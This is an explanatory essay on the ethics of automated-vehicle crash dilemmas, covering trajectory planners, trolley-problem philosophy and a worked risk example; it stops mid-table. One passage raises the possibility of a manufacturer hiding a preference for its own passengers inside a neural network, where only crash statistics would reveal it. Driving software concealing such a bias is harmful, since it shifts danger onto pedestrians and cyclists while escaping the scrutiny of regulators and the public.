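# Which ethical principles should govern automated decisions that risk human lives

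## The decision a machine makes before a crash

A vehicle is automated while software, rather than a human driver, controls its steering and braking. It faces a crash dilemma when every available manoeuvre would harm someone or put someone at serious risk, and the choice of manoeuvre affects who that is. The ethics of crash dilemmas concerns which moral principles the software should follow in these situations and who has the authority to choose them. The same questions apply to driverless trains and any other machine whose settings determine who faces a danger, but most of the arguments, experiments and law concern cars, and most of that work dates from 2014 or later.

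Better sensors and faster computers will prevent many crashes, but not all. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) describes an automated car waiting at a traffic signal, with queued vehicles on every side, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with complete knowledge of its surroundings and almost no reaction delay, the car cannot avoid a collision, though it may be able to make it less severe. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, meaning a position from which every possible path ends in a collision. On public roads, an unpredictable driver, pedestrian or deer can put a car in one at any time.

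People have already died in crashes of cars with automated steering. Nyholm (2023) describes the two best-known cases in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. In 2016 a man died when his Tesla, in "autopilot" mode, drove into a white truck that the sensors had not properly distinguished from the bright sky. In 2018 an experimental Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. As far as anyone has shown, neither crash was a dilemma in which software weighed one person against another, so the two cases don't show how often a car will have to "choose" whom to kill.

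### A reflex and a rule

A human driver in an emergency is frightened, has a narrow field of view and has only a second or two to act. The driver's response is closer to a reflex than a decision, and other people mostly judge it that way. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, imagines a driver who is startled by a small animal, veers into oncoming traffic and kills a family. The driver is unlikely to be prosecuted on those facts alone, having shown no forethought, malice or negligence. The people who program a car do not have this excuse because they are not in an emergency when they decide how it should respond, and Lin concludes that they have a responsibility to do better than a startled driver would.

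The car responds to what its sensors detect at the time, but someone coded the logic that turns sensor data into a swerve "months or years ago", as Goodall puts it. The moral choice is therefore made long before a pedestrian steps out. Nyholm reports that in a 1996 book the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance with this same feature. Someone must set it in advance either to rush dying patients to hospital even if that means crashing into pedestrians, or never to do so.

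Handing control back to a person does not restore the human reflex. Lin cites simulator experiments in which drivers who had been reading or napping needed up to 40 seconds to understand the traffic around them again, while a typical accident allows one or two seconds. Software that learns from examples instead of following written rules still depends on human decisions, because somebody picks the examples and decides what counts as a good response. Goodall also warns that a system trained on human behaviour may copy what drivers do under pressure, such as shoving a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to save themselves, when the designers wanted it to do what drivers believe is right. Schäffner (2020), in *Between Real World and Thought Experiment*, accordingly treats the design of a crash algorithm as a human decision throughout.

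One option is for the car to brake in its lane. Hölzer (2025) argues in *Enter Technico* that cars should brake by default rather than steer evasively. This may be the right rule, but it still needs a justification. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021) ask in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* whether people would accept it if braking meant hitting a child in the middle of the road and swerving meant hitting a wall. Braking hard can also be the more dangerous choice in ordinary conditions, such as on a wet road or when another car is following too closely.

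Automated decisions also differ from a driver's reflex in scale. Human drivers react differently to the same emergency, so nobody can predict which kind of road user will be harmed most. A manufacturer installs the same software in every vehicle of a fleet, so they all respond to similar emergencies in the same way. If the software tends to steer towards cyclists, cyclists as a group suffer the harm year after year, and none of them agreed to it. The pattern may also be hard to detect. Goodall worries that a manufacturer could hide a strong preference for its own customers inside a neural network (a learned system whose reasoning people cannot easily read), where only a study of long-term crash trends would reveal it.

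### How the software picks a path

The trajectory planner is the part of the software that matters most here. Several times a second, it generates possible paths, scores them and selects one. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a version with four steps. The planner first samples many paths from the car's present position and speed, and estimates the risk each path creates for each road user, defined as the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. It then sorts the paths into levels of acceptability, and considers a path above a risk ceiling only when no better path exists. Next it gives each path in the best available level a single score that combines risk with comfort and progress towards the destination, where lower is better. Finally it sends the path with the lowest score to the steering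 and brakes, and the cycle repeats with new sensor data.

An automated car's planner can protect its passenger by shifting danger onto other people, even if the engineer meant only to build a safe car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports that most planners that account for risk estimate it only from the car's own side or assume it is the same for everybody. But a collision between a car and a cyclist has very different consequences for each. The paper compares two planners in 683 simulated traffic scenarios, one that counted only the car's own risk and one that counted the risk on both sides. The second planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the car, whereas real drivers would, so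 the exact figures may not carry over to a street, but the direction of the effect is what one would expect.

Something similar happens if the designers aim only to avoid crashes. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, observe that a car built that way has no basis for a choice once every path is likely to end in casualties, yet it will still take one. If the planner gives every collision the same large penalty, the penalties cancel out and the car's path depends on the smaller terms in the score. The car then hits whoever is at the end of the smoothest swerve.

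Commercial pressure also favors passengers. They have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them above all else, as Geisslinger and colleagues note, and manufacturers have an incentive to sell them such cars. A fall in crashes would not show whether cars were favoring their passengers, because, as Hölzer points out, a system could reduce the total while shifting some of the remaining harm from people inside vehicles to people outside them.

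### Three families of ethical theory

So the scoring contains value judgements even if nobody has thought about them. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) calls the question of which values the scoring should contain the "moral design problem". The proposed answers draw on three long-standing families of ethical theory.

Consequentialist theories hold that the right act is the one with the best results. For a car, this usually means taking the path with the least expected harm. Applying the theory requires a measure of harm, and a bad measure leads to bad decisions. Goodall notes that a car that measured harm in insurance dollars would aim for the cheaper of two vehicles.

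Deontological theories hold that people have duties and rights that a better overall outcome does not automatically override. A deontologist can accept that two deaths are worse than one and still deny that the car may kill one person to save two. These duties are hard for a programmer to state, since a literal ban on injuring anyone would forbid sudden braking, which can cause whiplash.

According to contractualist theories, a rule is right if everyone who must live under it could agree to it, or if none of them could reasonably reject it. In one version, often called contractarian, the right rule is the one self-interested people would choose if they did not know whether they would be the occupant, the pedestrian or the cyclist in a future accident. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) examines an argument from these assumptions to a rule of minimising harm, so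 contractarians and consequentialists may support the same crash rule.

### The tunnel problem

Most early discussion was only about how the car should react. Jason Millar, a philosopher who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, also asked who should decide. He raised the question in *An ethical dilemma* (2014), an essay for the robotics site Robohub, using a case he named the tunnel problem. You are riding in an automated car on a single-lane mountain road, near the entrance to a narrow tunnel. A child tries to run across, trips and lies in the middle of the lane. The car can go straight and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you. Millar modelled this on the philosophers' trolley cases, which are imagined cases with a few options and certain outcomes. He thinks the tunnel problem has no obviously correct answer.

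Millar uses an analogy with medicine to argue about who should decide. For the person in the car, the tunnel problem amounts to an end-of-life decision. In a hospital, such decisions generally belong to the patient, who may refuse chemotherapy or resuscitation. Doctors who impose their own answer act paternalistically, which medical ethics condemns except in special circumstances. Millar thinks a designer who settles the tunnel problem for every customer does the same thing, and he calls this "paternalism by design". He would rather let users record their own preferences. A very old passenger might always choose to die in place of a child, while others might never choose to swerve, and he regards both preferences as reasonable. He would offer users only the choices serious enough to call for consent, not a menu for every conceivable accident.

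Under the proposal, the passenger would have to choose in advance, as the engineer does, rather than react by reflex. An override switch is no solution, as the philosopher Roger Crisp remarks in the Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*, because there may be no time to use it. Schäffner describes the result as several layers of decision-making involving both programmers and passengers. The programmers would presumably still write the list of settings from which passengers pick.

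The analogy has a more serious problem. A patient who refuses chemotherapy bears the result, but a passenger who chooses "straight on" passes the result to a child who had no say in the choice. Respect for autonomy seems a good reason to let people sacrifice themselves, but a much weaker reason to let them sacrifice someone else.

In a poll of Robohub readers by the Open Roboethics Initiative, published on the site as *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), 64 per cent of respondents said that the car should go straight on and kill the child. Asked who should decide, 44 per cent named the passenger, 33 per cent lawmakers and only 12 per cent the designer or manufacturer, who will make the decision unless a rule prevents it. The respondents were visitors to a robotics website who chose to answer, so we can infer little from the percentages about the public at large.

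### The three-option example

The tunnel problem has two people, two options and no uncertainty. Real emergencies are messier, and the software has to compare how likely the outcomes are as well as how bad they are. In another of Goodall's cases, a bus veers into an automated car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only itself; hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash; or try to squeeze past, which will probably cause a severe crash but might avoid any crash.

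The following example keeps that feature and adds people with different claims. An automated car carries one occupant. Two pedestrians are crossing the road ahead against the signal, and the car cannot stop in time. A cyclist is riding lawfully in the next lane, and the car could hit a barrier instead. The table gives invented figures for each person's risk of death under each manoeuvre.

| Manoeuvre | Occupant | Each pedestrian | Cyclist | Total |
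|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Swerve towards the cyclist | 0.04 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Steer into the barrier | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

The total is the expected number of deaths. It adds up the risks of all four people, counting the pedestrians' risk twice because there are two of them. If a hundred cars met this emergency and all of them braked, about 62 people would die, two of them occupants and sixty of them pedestrians. The total is not the probability that somebody dies. Under braking, the chance that at least one pedestrian dies could be anywhere from 0.30, if the two always live or die together, to 0.60, if the collision never kills both.

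Later sections apply one principle at a time to this table, and the example is simplified for that purpose. It counts deaths but not injuries, and it treats the probabilities as exact, although a real planner would have rough estimates from imperfect sensors. It also assumes that the software can tell that the pedestrians are crossing against the signal and that the cyclist is doing nothing wrong. The age, sex and occupation of the four people are unspecified unless a later section supplies them.

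## Killing, letting die and using a person as a means

Swerving towards the cyclist has the lowest expected number of deaths in the three-option example. Many people would still hesitate to program a car to do it, because the cyclist is in no danger unless the car turns. Philosophers have proposed three distinctions that might justify this hesitation. The distinctions give the same answer in many familiar cases, so they are easy to confuse.

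The doctrine of double effect concerns intention. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though causing the same harm on purpose, whether as a goal or as a means to one, would be wrong. The distinction between doing and allowing concerns causation, and holds that causing a harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent one. The means principle concerns the victim's role. It forbids harming a person by using them as a means of saving others, even where harming that person as a side effect would be permissible.

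Whether we kill someone or let them die is a separate question from whether we aim at their death. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) describes a hospital that could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. Staff who went ahead would kill him without aiming at his death or having any use for it, so only the distinction between doing and allowing counts against them. In another of her cases, we are about to feed a beggar but stop because medical researchers need bodies, so we would be aiming at his death while only allowing it.

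Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, describes a driver who turns a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, purely because the one is his enemy. The doctrine of double effect condemns this because he intends a death. The enemy's body plays no part in saving the five, though, so the driver isn't using him as a means. Kamm thinks turning the trolley is still permissible, whatever the motive reveals about the driver. The difference between intention and causation matters for software because it is hard to attribute intentions to a scoring function, but an engineer can at least trace what causes what.

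### Foot's driver and judge

Foot was writing about abortion and Catholic moralists' use of the doctrine of double effect. She tested the doctrine by comparing two cases. In the first, a tram is out of control and its driver can only choose which of two narrow tracks it takes. One choice would kill five workmen, and the other would kill a single workman. In the second, rioters will kill five hostages unless a court punishes someone for a crime. Nobody knows the real culprit, but the judge could frame an innocent man and have him executed. Either the driver or the judge could save five people by causing one death. Most people say that the driver should steer towards the one man, but are appalled by the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

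Double effect explains the difference between the driver and the judge. The driver's plan still works if the man on the track finds a foothold in the tunnel wall and survives. But the judge needs his victim to die, so if the hanging fails, he must have the man killed another way.

Foot once found this argument conclusive but later gave it up. One difficulty is deciding which effects count as intended. She imagines explorers in a flooding cave, trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit. They have dynamite, and they might protest that they never wanted to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Nobody would accept the excuse, but it is hard to say how closely an effect must be tied to a plan to count as intended. The hospital gas case is a more direct objection, because the sixth patient's death is plainly a side effect and releasing the fumes still seems wrong.

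Foot's own explanation distinguishes negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them. Negative duties are generally stricter: one may not commit murder even to feed one's own starving children. The tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one man to help five, which the stricter negative duty forbids. A doctor who can give one patient a massive dose of a scarce drug, or five patients a fifth of it each, is choosing between positive duties and may save the five. Killing someone for spare parts and releasing the gas are both like the judge's case. Foot claims only that helping more people is not enough by itself to justify injuring one, and she leaves open whether it could be justified if enough were at stake.

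### The bystander at the switch

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, named the trolley problem in a 1976 article and wrote the best-known version of the spare-parts case. In it, a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs, and a healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up but declines to donate. On Foot's account, the driver may turn the trolley because he must kill either one person or five, but the surgeon, who must either kill one or let five die, may not operate.

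In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) changes the case so that the driver has fainted after his brakes failed, and a passer-by can throw a switch to send the trolley onto the side track. If he throws it, he kills one person, and if he doesn't, he lets five die but kills nobody. The surgeon also chooses between killing one and letting five die, so by Foot's explanation, the passer-by may not throw the switch. Thomson thought that he may, though he doesn't have to. If she is right, killing one is not always worse than letting five die, and something else must explain why it would be wrong for the surgeon to kill.

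The means principle is an obvious candidate explanation. Under Thomson's test, the agent uses the one person only if the rescue would have failed had that person vanished just beforehand. The surgeon therefore needs the young man, whereas the bystander could save the five even if the side track were empty. But suppose the side track loops back to the five, and the trolley will stop before reaching them only because the workman's heavy body blocks it. The bystander then needs the workman too. Thomson did not believe that a few extra metres of track could make a major moral difference, so she concluded that "using a person" was not the explanation either.

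She then considered a case in which a large man is leaning over the railing of a footbridge, and pushing him into the trolley's path would kill him and save the five. Everyone she asked said that this would be wrong. She explained the whole set of cases with a "distributive exemption", which permits us to make something that already threatens many people threaten fewer instead, provided that the steps we take do not themselves violate an important right of the few. Pushing the man off the bridge fails this condition because it would wrong him even if he landed unhurt, whereas turning the trolley would violate nobody's rights if it happened to miss the workman.

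The right can also come from a promise. In one variant, the side track has been out of use for ten years, and the mayor has put picnic tables on it and guaranteed that no trolley will ever come. Thomson thinks the mayor may not turn the trolley onto a convalescent eating lunch there, and she was surprised that some people disagree. She also admitted that she could not say why only redirecting threats should be exempt.

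### Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm

Kamm tries to supply the missing reason by looking at how the harm and the rescue are causally connected. When the trolley turns away, nothing further has to happen for the five to be safe from it, because their safety consists in its moving away. So the one person's death is caused by an event that already includes the rescue. If a bomb stops the trolley and a fragment kills a bystander, the death is instead caused by the explosion, which is only a means of making the five safe.

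Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm, roughly, permits an act when the greater good, or something that amounts to part of it, causes the lesser harm. It rules out an act when a mere means to the good directly causes the harm, or when the harm is itself such a means. If the five are sitting on a large turntable, for example, we may rotate them out of the trolley's way even if their arrival in the safe area starts a rockslide that kills someone. But we may not drive a second trolley into the first to knock it aside if the second one runs somebody over on the way, even though that death would be only a side effect. She suggests that in the permissible cases one person takes the place of others in facing a danger, while in the impermissible ones we treat a person as subordinate to them.

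The principle accounts for the gas, the bomb and the footbridge together, which neither double effect nor Foot's duties can do. But it fails in cases that Kamm herself constructs. In one, a trolley and a deadly tractor are both approaching the five. Turning the trolley will kill one person, but as it turns it will press a switch that stops the tractor. Turning it seems permissible, but the principle as stated would forbid it because moving the trolley does not by itself make the five safe. Kamm presents the principle as a direction to explore and expects it to need revision.

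### Thomson changes her mind

In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), Thomson withdrew the judgement that had posed a problem for Foot's account. Her argument, as Kamm reconstructs it, starts with a bystander who has three choices: turn the trolley right and kill a workman, turn it left and kill himself, or do nothing and let five people die.

1. Someone who wants to do a good deed, and could pay for it himself, may not make another person pay instead. So the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the workman.
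2. Nobody has a duty to give up his life for five strangers. So the bystander may do nothing.
3. A person who would refuse to pay this price himself cannot decently impose it on someone else when he happens to have no way of paying. So he may not turn the trolley in the original case, where only the workman's track is available.
4. Even a bystander who would gladly die for the five may not turn it, because the workman has no duty to die for them and has not agreed to.
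5. The driver's position is different. If he does not turn he unjustly kills five people, and a person must not kill five if he can kill one instead.

If all this is right, Foot's original explanation works, but Kamm disputes nearly every step. One step is the claim that a person may not impose on someone else a loss he would not bear himself. Against it, she imagines that five people are drowning and two men on the shore each have a spare life preserver. Each ought to throw his own, but if one of them selfishly keeps his, it is still not wrong for him to throw the other man's. She also doubts that what holds when there are three choices must hold when there are two, since a choice between oneself and another person may call for a kind of equal treatment that is not otherwise required.

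She also rejects the appeal to consent. In her view, we may put a shield around the five knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill somebody else who has not agreed, even though none of us would have to put up the shield if the trolley were going to bounce towards us. A reader who agrees with Thomson's later view might reject this judgement.

Kamm's objection to the fifth step is harder to answer. Suppose the driver can stop his trolley only by pressing a button that topples a man from a bridge onto the track. If he doesn't press it, he kills five, so by Thomson's rule he should press it. Yet pressing it seems as bad as the surgeon's operation. So even if Foot was right about bystanders, she needs a further principle to limit how drivers may kill. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article by the philosopher Peter Graham, also argues that the reversal was a mistake.

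### Is the car a driver or a bystander?

It matters a good deal whether a vehicle that stays in its lane counts as killing the people it hits or as letting them die. Thomson's 2008 article describes a case very close to the three-option example. A driver's brakes fail with five people ahead of him. He can carry on, steer right and kill one person, or steer left and kill himself. If he lets go of the steering wheel, the car will still hit the five, and Thomson thinks he could not plausibly say he had merely let them die. Thomson had already noted in 1985 that a driver can kill people by "just sitting there, doing nothing".

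*What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, a post on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, gives a simpler case. A trolley is carrying a patient to hospital when the driver sees a person trapped on the track. If the driver stops, the patient will die of existing injuries. The driver plainly has to stop, and the best explanation seems to be that carrying on would be doing harm.

Hübner and White disagree. They think the designer of a crash algorithm is arguably closer to Thomson's bystander than to Foot's driver, because the designer is a third party deciding about other people's emergency. On this reading, the people in the car's path have a claim to be rescued, but anyone the car would have to swerve into has a stronger right to be left alone, so the car should follow a rule against swerving into occupied lanes or pavements.

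The designer is further from the crash than any driver, but there is still a reason to count lane-keeping as something the designer does rather than allows. For Foot, an agent allows a harm only if a sequence of events is already under way and the agent could interrupt it. When the designer writes the rule "brake and stay in lane", no such sequence is under way and nobody is standing in the road. The designer is helping to determine where a heavy machine will go once the company has sent it out.

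Deciding on an omission in advance does not always turn it into an act. A lifeboat station that decides in January not to launch in severe storms does not kill the sailors it fails to reach in March. The lifeboat and the automated car differ in the source of the danger. Kamm distinguishes killing from letting die partly by asking whether the victim would have lived if the agent and the agent's equipment had not existed. She has life-support machines in mind, but the same question applies to roads. The sailors would have drowned even if there had been no lifeboat station. Pedestrians in front of an automated car would be safe if the car were not there, so if it fatally hits them, it kills them rather than letting them die, whether it steers or stays in its lane and however long ago someone made that decision.

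Foot's driver is therefore the better model when the car itself is the danger, and Thomson's bystander is better when the danger comes from elsewhere and the car could intervene. Most crash dilemmas resemble the driver's. Hübner and White's separate argument, based on what different people near a road may reasonably expect, does not depend on this point.

The answer affects how far we can rely on Thomson's reversal. Hölzer suggests that giving up the old intuition about the bystander would in practice mean no longer treating redirection as an option for cars, and notes that Thomson did give it up. But Thomson gave it up only for bystanders and continued to hold that a driver who would otherwise kill five must turn. Her later view therefore supports a ban on swerving only if the car is not like a driver. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, asks how we could justify such a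 ban if we accept that the trolley should be diverted. If staying in lane is also killing, the distinction between killing and letting die cannot justify the ban.

A car's present course may still matter morally. Kamm compares two trolley drivers. The first is stopped at a fork, where staying put will kill many people, going left will kill Jim and going right will kill Joe. The second is already heading for Joe. Kamm thinks the first driver may toss a coin but doubts that the second may, although both would be killing someone either way. It is hard to say which driver a trajectory planner resembles, because the planner scores a new set of paths several times a second, and none of them is the path the car is "already on" unless an engineer gives one that status.

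### A motorcyclist and a microcar

Keeling describes a bystander case in which a motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If an automated car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit the pedestrians and kill them. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the skid, leaving the pedestrians unharmed. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, because requiring it to kill would be too demanding. He uses the case against the view that avoiding harm is all that matters in a collision, since that view would require the car to hit the motorcyclist.

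The car did not create this danger, and the pedestrians would be no safer without it. Programming the response in advance does not change that, so a manufacturer that programs its cars to brake here is declining to rescue people. The case supports Keeling's negative conclusion, at least for anyone who shares his judgement. It gives less support to the claim that the difference between doing and allowing explains that judgement. Ramming the motorcyclist is also an attack aimed at him, so the doctrine of double effect may count against it too. On the other side, Foot remarks that it may matter whether someone's presence is itself the threat, as this motorcyclist's is. The case also can't decide between Foot and Thomson's 1985 position, because ramming may be permissible even if braking is too.

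In a review of Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's 2025 book on self-driving cars, Hölzer discusses their Microcar case, which they built as a road version of the footbridge case. The brakes of an empty automated car fail as it approaches a red light with five pedestrians in front of it. The only way to save them is to send a small automated vehicle with one passenger into the car's path. Paulo and Kirchmair judge this impermissible, although they allow that a car may swerve to save a larger group. They call the case "somewhat far-fetched", and Hölzer thinks they overestimate what connected vehicles will be able to do.

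Even if the case is far-fetched, it is awkward for several of the principles. On Foot's account, the answer seems to depend on who operates the vehicles. If one company controls both, it will kill either five people or one, and should do the least injury. If a traffic-control centre sends the microcar, it would be killing one person to rescue five, and should not. It is odd for the passenger's protection to depend on who operates the vehicles. Thomson's surgeon case suggests that the company has no more right than the traffic-control centre to sacrifice the passenger. In one version, the surgeon has carelessly given his five patients the drug that ruined their organs, so he will have killed them if they die. Thomson still thinks that he may not cut up the young man to save them.

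The means principle is less help than one would expect. The microcar would stop the runaway car just as well with nobody in it, so by Thomson's vanishing test the passenger is not being used, unlike the man on the footbridge, whose weight would stop the trolley. One can reply that driving a vehicle into a crash with someone strapped inside is too close to using that person for the difference to matter, which is the same difficulty as in the dynamite case. Thomson's theory of rights avoids this difficulty because driving a passenger into the path of a runaway car infringes an important right of his. Kamm's principle avoids it because the microcar is a tool that directly causes harm, like the second trolley.

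### The distinctions applied to the three-option example

The table shows what the main principles imply when the car can brake, swerve towards the cyclist or hit the barrier. It measures injury by the expected number of deaths, which is open to dispute.

| Principle | Brake in lane | Swerve towards the cyclist | Steer into the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect and the means principle | No objection | No objection | No objection |
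| Foot, car as driver | Wrong | Required | Wrong |
| Foot, car as bystander | Permitted | Very hard to justify | Very hard to justify |
| Thomson (1985), car as bystander | Permitted | Permitted if the burden is smaller | Permitted if the burden is smaller |
| Kamm | Permitted | Permitted if the harm is smaller | Permitted if the harm is smaller |

None of the manoeuvres uses anyone as a means. Swerving would protect the pedestrians at least as well if the cyclist were not there, and the barrier would stop the car even if it were empty. For a similar reason, the harms count as side effects under the doctrine of double effect, as long as nobody has designed the planner to aim at a particular person. The doctrine also requires the good to outweigh these harms. Swerving removes 0.60 expected deaths among the pedestrians and adds 0.50 for the cyclist and occupant together, and the doctrine does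 not settle whether a net reduction of 0.10 is enough.

If the car is like Foot's driver, it should do the least injury, which means choosing the option with a total of 0.52, where the cyclist bears nearly all the risk. If it is like a bystander, braking is the morally safe choice even though it has the highest total. Thomson's exemption allows a bystander to move a danger from more people to fewer, but she stated it for cases where the deaths are certain. Here the danger would move from two people at 0.30 each to one at 0.48, and it isn't obvious that this is the smaller burden.

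In her 2008 article, Thomson held that a driver who can save the five by killing himself has a duty to do so. If an automated car steers into the barrier to save them, however, the person who dies is a passenger who may not have touched the controls since getting in. Steering into the barrier therefore means killing a third party, unless there is some reason to treat the passenger as the driver.

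The means principle would apply if the case changed slightly, so that the next lane curved back towards the crossing and the car stopped short of the pedestrians only because hitting the cyclist slowed it down. This is a road version of the loop case. The risks in the table might not change, so a planner that scores paths by risk alone would treat both cases alike. Engineers could in principle check for this by deleting each road user from the simulation in turn and seeing whether the path becomes more dangerous for the others. It is doubtful that they should, since Thomson in 1985 and Kamm both think that the loop makes turning the trolley no worse.

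### The consequentialist's reply

A consequentialist can accept that people draw these distinctions but hold that they only describe human psychology and give no one a reason to choose one action over another. On this view, the two pedestrians and the cyclist all have the same interest in not dying, whether the car would kill them or let them die.

*Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022), an ethics course handout, repeats two cases from the 1976 article that differ only in whether a man kills his wife or lets her die. Alfred wants his wife dead and puts cleaning fluid in her coffee. Bert wants his wife dead, sees her put cleaning fluid in her coffee by mistake, and withholds the antidote. Bert seems no better than Alfred. Foot could agree, because she accepts that starving one's child is as bad as poisoning it. But she denies that letting die is always as bad as killing.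 Most people fail to send food to distant famines, and it would be absurd to say that they might as well have sent poison.

In 2001 the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues studied what causes these judgements by scanning people's brains as they considered both sorts of dilemma. Cases like pushing the man off the bridge engaged regions associated with emotion more strongly, while cases like throwing the switch engaged regions associated with controlled reasoning. If people object to the push only because they recoil from shoving someone, their objection gives no reason to restrict a machine. Thomson herself later explained away the judgement about the bystander in a similar way. She thought people excuse him because turning a trolley is a less "drastic" assault than a push.

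Kamm has evidence against both versions, although it too consists of judgements about cases. Toppling the man by pressing a button seems as wrong as pushing him, so physical contact can't be the whole explanation. It also seems wrong to send a second trolley over a bystander to knock the first one aside, although the agent is again only turning a trolley.

In any case, knowing what causes a judgement does not refute it, and the consequentialist's own starting point, that five deaths are worse than one, is also something people find obvious. The consequentialist has a stronger argument in the fact that, after several decades, philosophers still have not agreed on a principle that separates the bystander case from the footbridge case. As Kamm describes the usual method, a philosopher proposes a principle, someone invents a case that breaks it, and the process repeats. The lack of agreement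 is some reason to doubt the finer distinctions, and a good reason not to write them into a planner.

The prohibition on sending in the microcar doesn't depend on any of them. Kamm and Thomson reach it from different premises, and a consequentialist can reach it too, because few people would board a vehicle that a network might drive into a collision for the benefit of strangers. There is no comparable consensus about the cyclist. A consequentialist who compares total expected deaths would say that swerving is right because it saves a tenth of an expected life. Someone who thinks that the car would only be letting the pedestrians die if it stayed on course would say that this saving is far too small to justify a 48 per cent chance of killing a person who was safe.

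## Whether trolley cases tell us about real crashes

Many engineers and some philosophers doubt that trolley cases are of any use to people who design automated cars. Unlike the agent in a trolley case, a car's planner works from rough estimates and may have dozens of paths to compare. Keeling restates these doubts as formal arguments and answers them. Three of the arguments concern how closely trolley cases resemble real driving. A fourth, that the choice is political and not moral, raises separate issues about authority.

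### Dilemmas that never happen

1. Trolley cases are relevant to dilemmas in which every option harms somebody and the agent chooses whom.
2. Automated vehicles will not meet such dilemmas.
3. So trolley cases are irrelevant to the values that a car's software should contain.

The usual reply is that the second premise is false, based on cases like Goodall's bus veering across a two-lane bridge. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defends the premise in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018). He argues that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to face a dilemma, while a car moving fast enough to face one probably lacks the control to decide who gets hurt. This seems too neat, since a car that can't stop in time can often still steer.

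Keeling accepts the premise for the sake of argument but objects that the conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that a kind of case is relevant only if cars will actually encounter it. He compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. The law assumes that gas particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, yet the law describes how many real gases behave. Trolley cases are idealised in the same way. They leave out most of what happens in a crash so that we can test whether one feature, such as killing as opposed to letting die, affects what is permissible.

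In a 2019 paper, Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez wrote that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm and that thinking about trolley dilemmas won't make cars much safer. Keeling agrees that it won't, but compares the objection to "criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver". Trolley cases can still test the claim that avoiding harm is all that matters. A surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save several others also minimises harm, so anyone who thinks the surgeon acts wrongly has to reject that claim.

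The reply defeats the argument as stated, but the comparison with gases is less reassuring than it sounds, because physicists can measure a real gas to find the pressures at which the law breaks down, and nobody can check a moral principle that way. The reply also doesn't answer a complaint about priorities. If dilemmas are very rare, a manufacturer with a fixed budget may save more lives by improving its sensors than by refining its ethical rules for crashes.

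### Risk and responsibility

1. In a trolley case the agent knows what each option will do, and the story usually leaves out who caused the danger.
2. In a real collision the car has only probabilities, and some of the people involved may be to blame or have a special claim to its protection.
3. These differences change which moral considerations apply.
4. So conclusions about trolley cases do not carry over to real collisions.

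Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made the best-known version of this argument in 2016, when they wrote that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known facts. The same year, Goodall used the title of a paper to call for a move away from trolley problems and toward risk management. In 2023, Nyholm still treated the usefulness of the comparison as disputed.

On responsibility, Keeling replies that trolley cases can't supply the whole of an ethics of crashes, but that a feature that matters doesn't stop mattering because other features matter too. This is partly right, but it assumes that moral features work more or less independently, which Shelly Kagan argued against in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988). For example, whether a car kills someone or lets them die may matter a great deal if the person is a blameless pedestrian, and much less if the person is a driver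 deliberately steering at a crowd. Keeling thinks we should apply the lessons of trolley cases to real crashes unless someone gives a good reason to expect a radical difference, and blame could sometimes be such a reason.

His answer about risk uses the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty. The car does not know which of several possible worlds it is in. In one the pedestrian steps into the road, and in another she stays on the kerb. The theory's best-known rule tells the car to choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

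EU(*a*) = cr(w₁) × u(*a*, w₁) + cr(w₂) × u(*a*, w₂) + … + cr(wₙ) × u(*a*, wₙ)

The car's credence cr(w) is the probability it assigns to world w, and u(*a*, w) is the moral value of what happens if the car does *a* in that world. In a trolley case one world has probability 1, so the rule only compares utilities. In a real crash several worlds have some probability, but somebody still has to decide what u should measure, and Keeling says that trolley cases are relevant to that decision. His notion of an outcome is broad enough for "the car killed her" and "the car let her die" to have different utilities.

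The three-option example shows how much depends on that decision. In one column, every death counts as −1. In the other, a death counts as −1.5 if the car causes it by leaving its lane. The probabilities are the same in both.

| Manoeuvre | All deaths count equally | Deaths from leaving the lane count 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|
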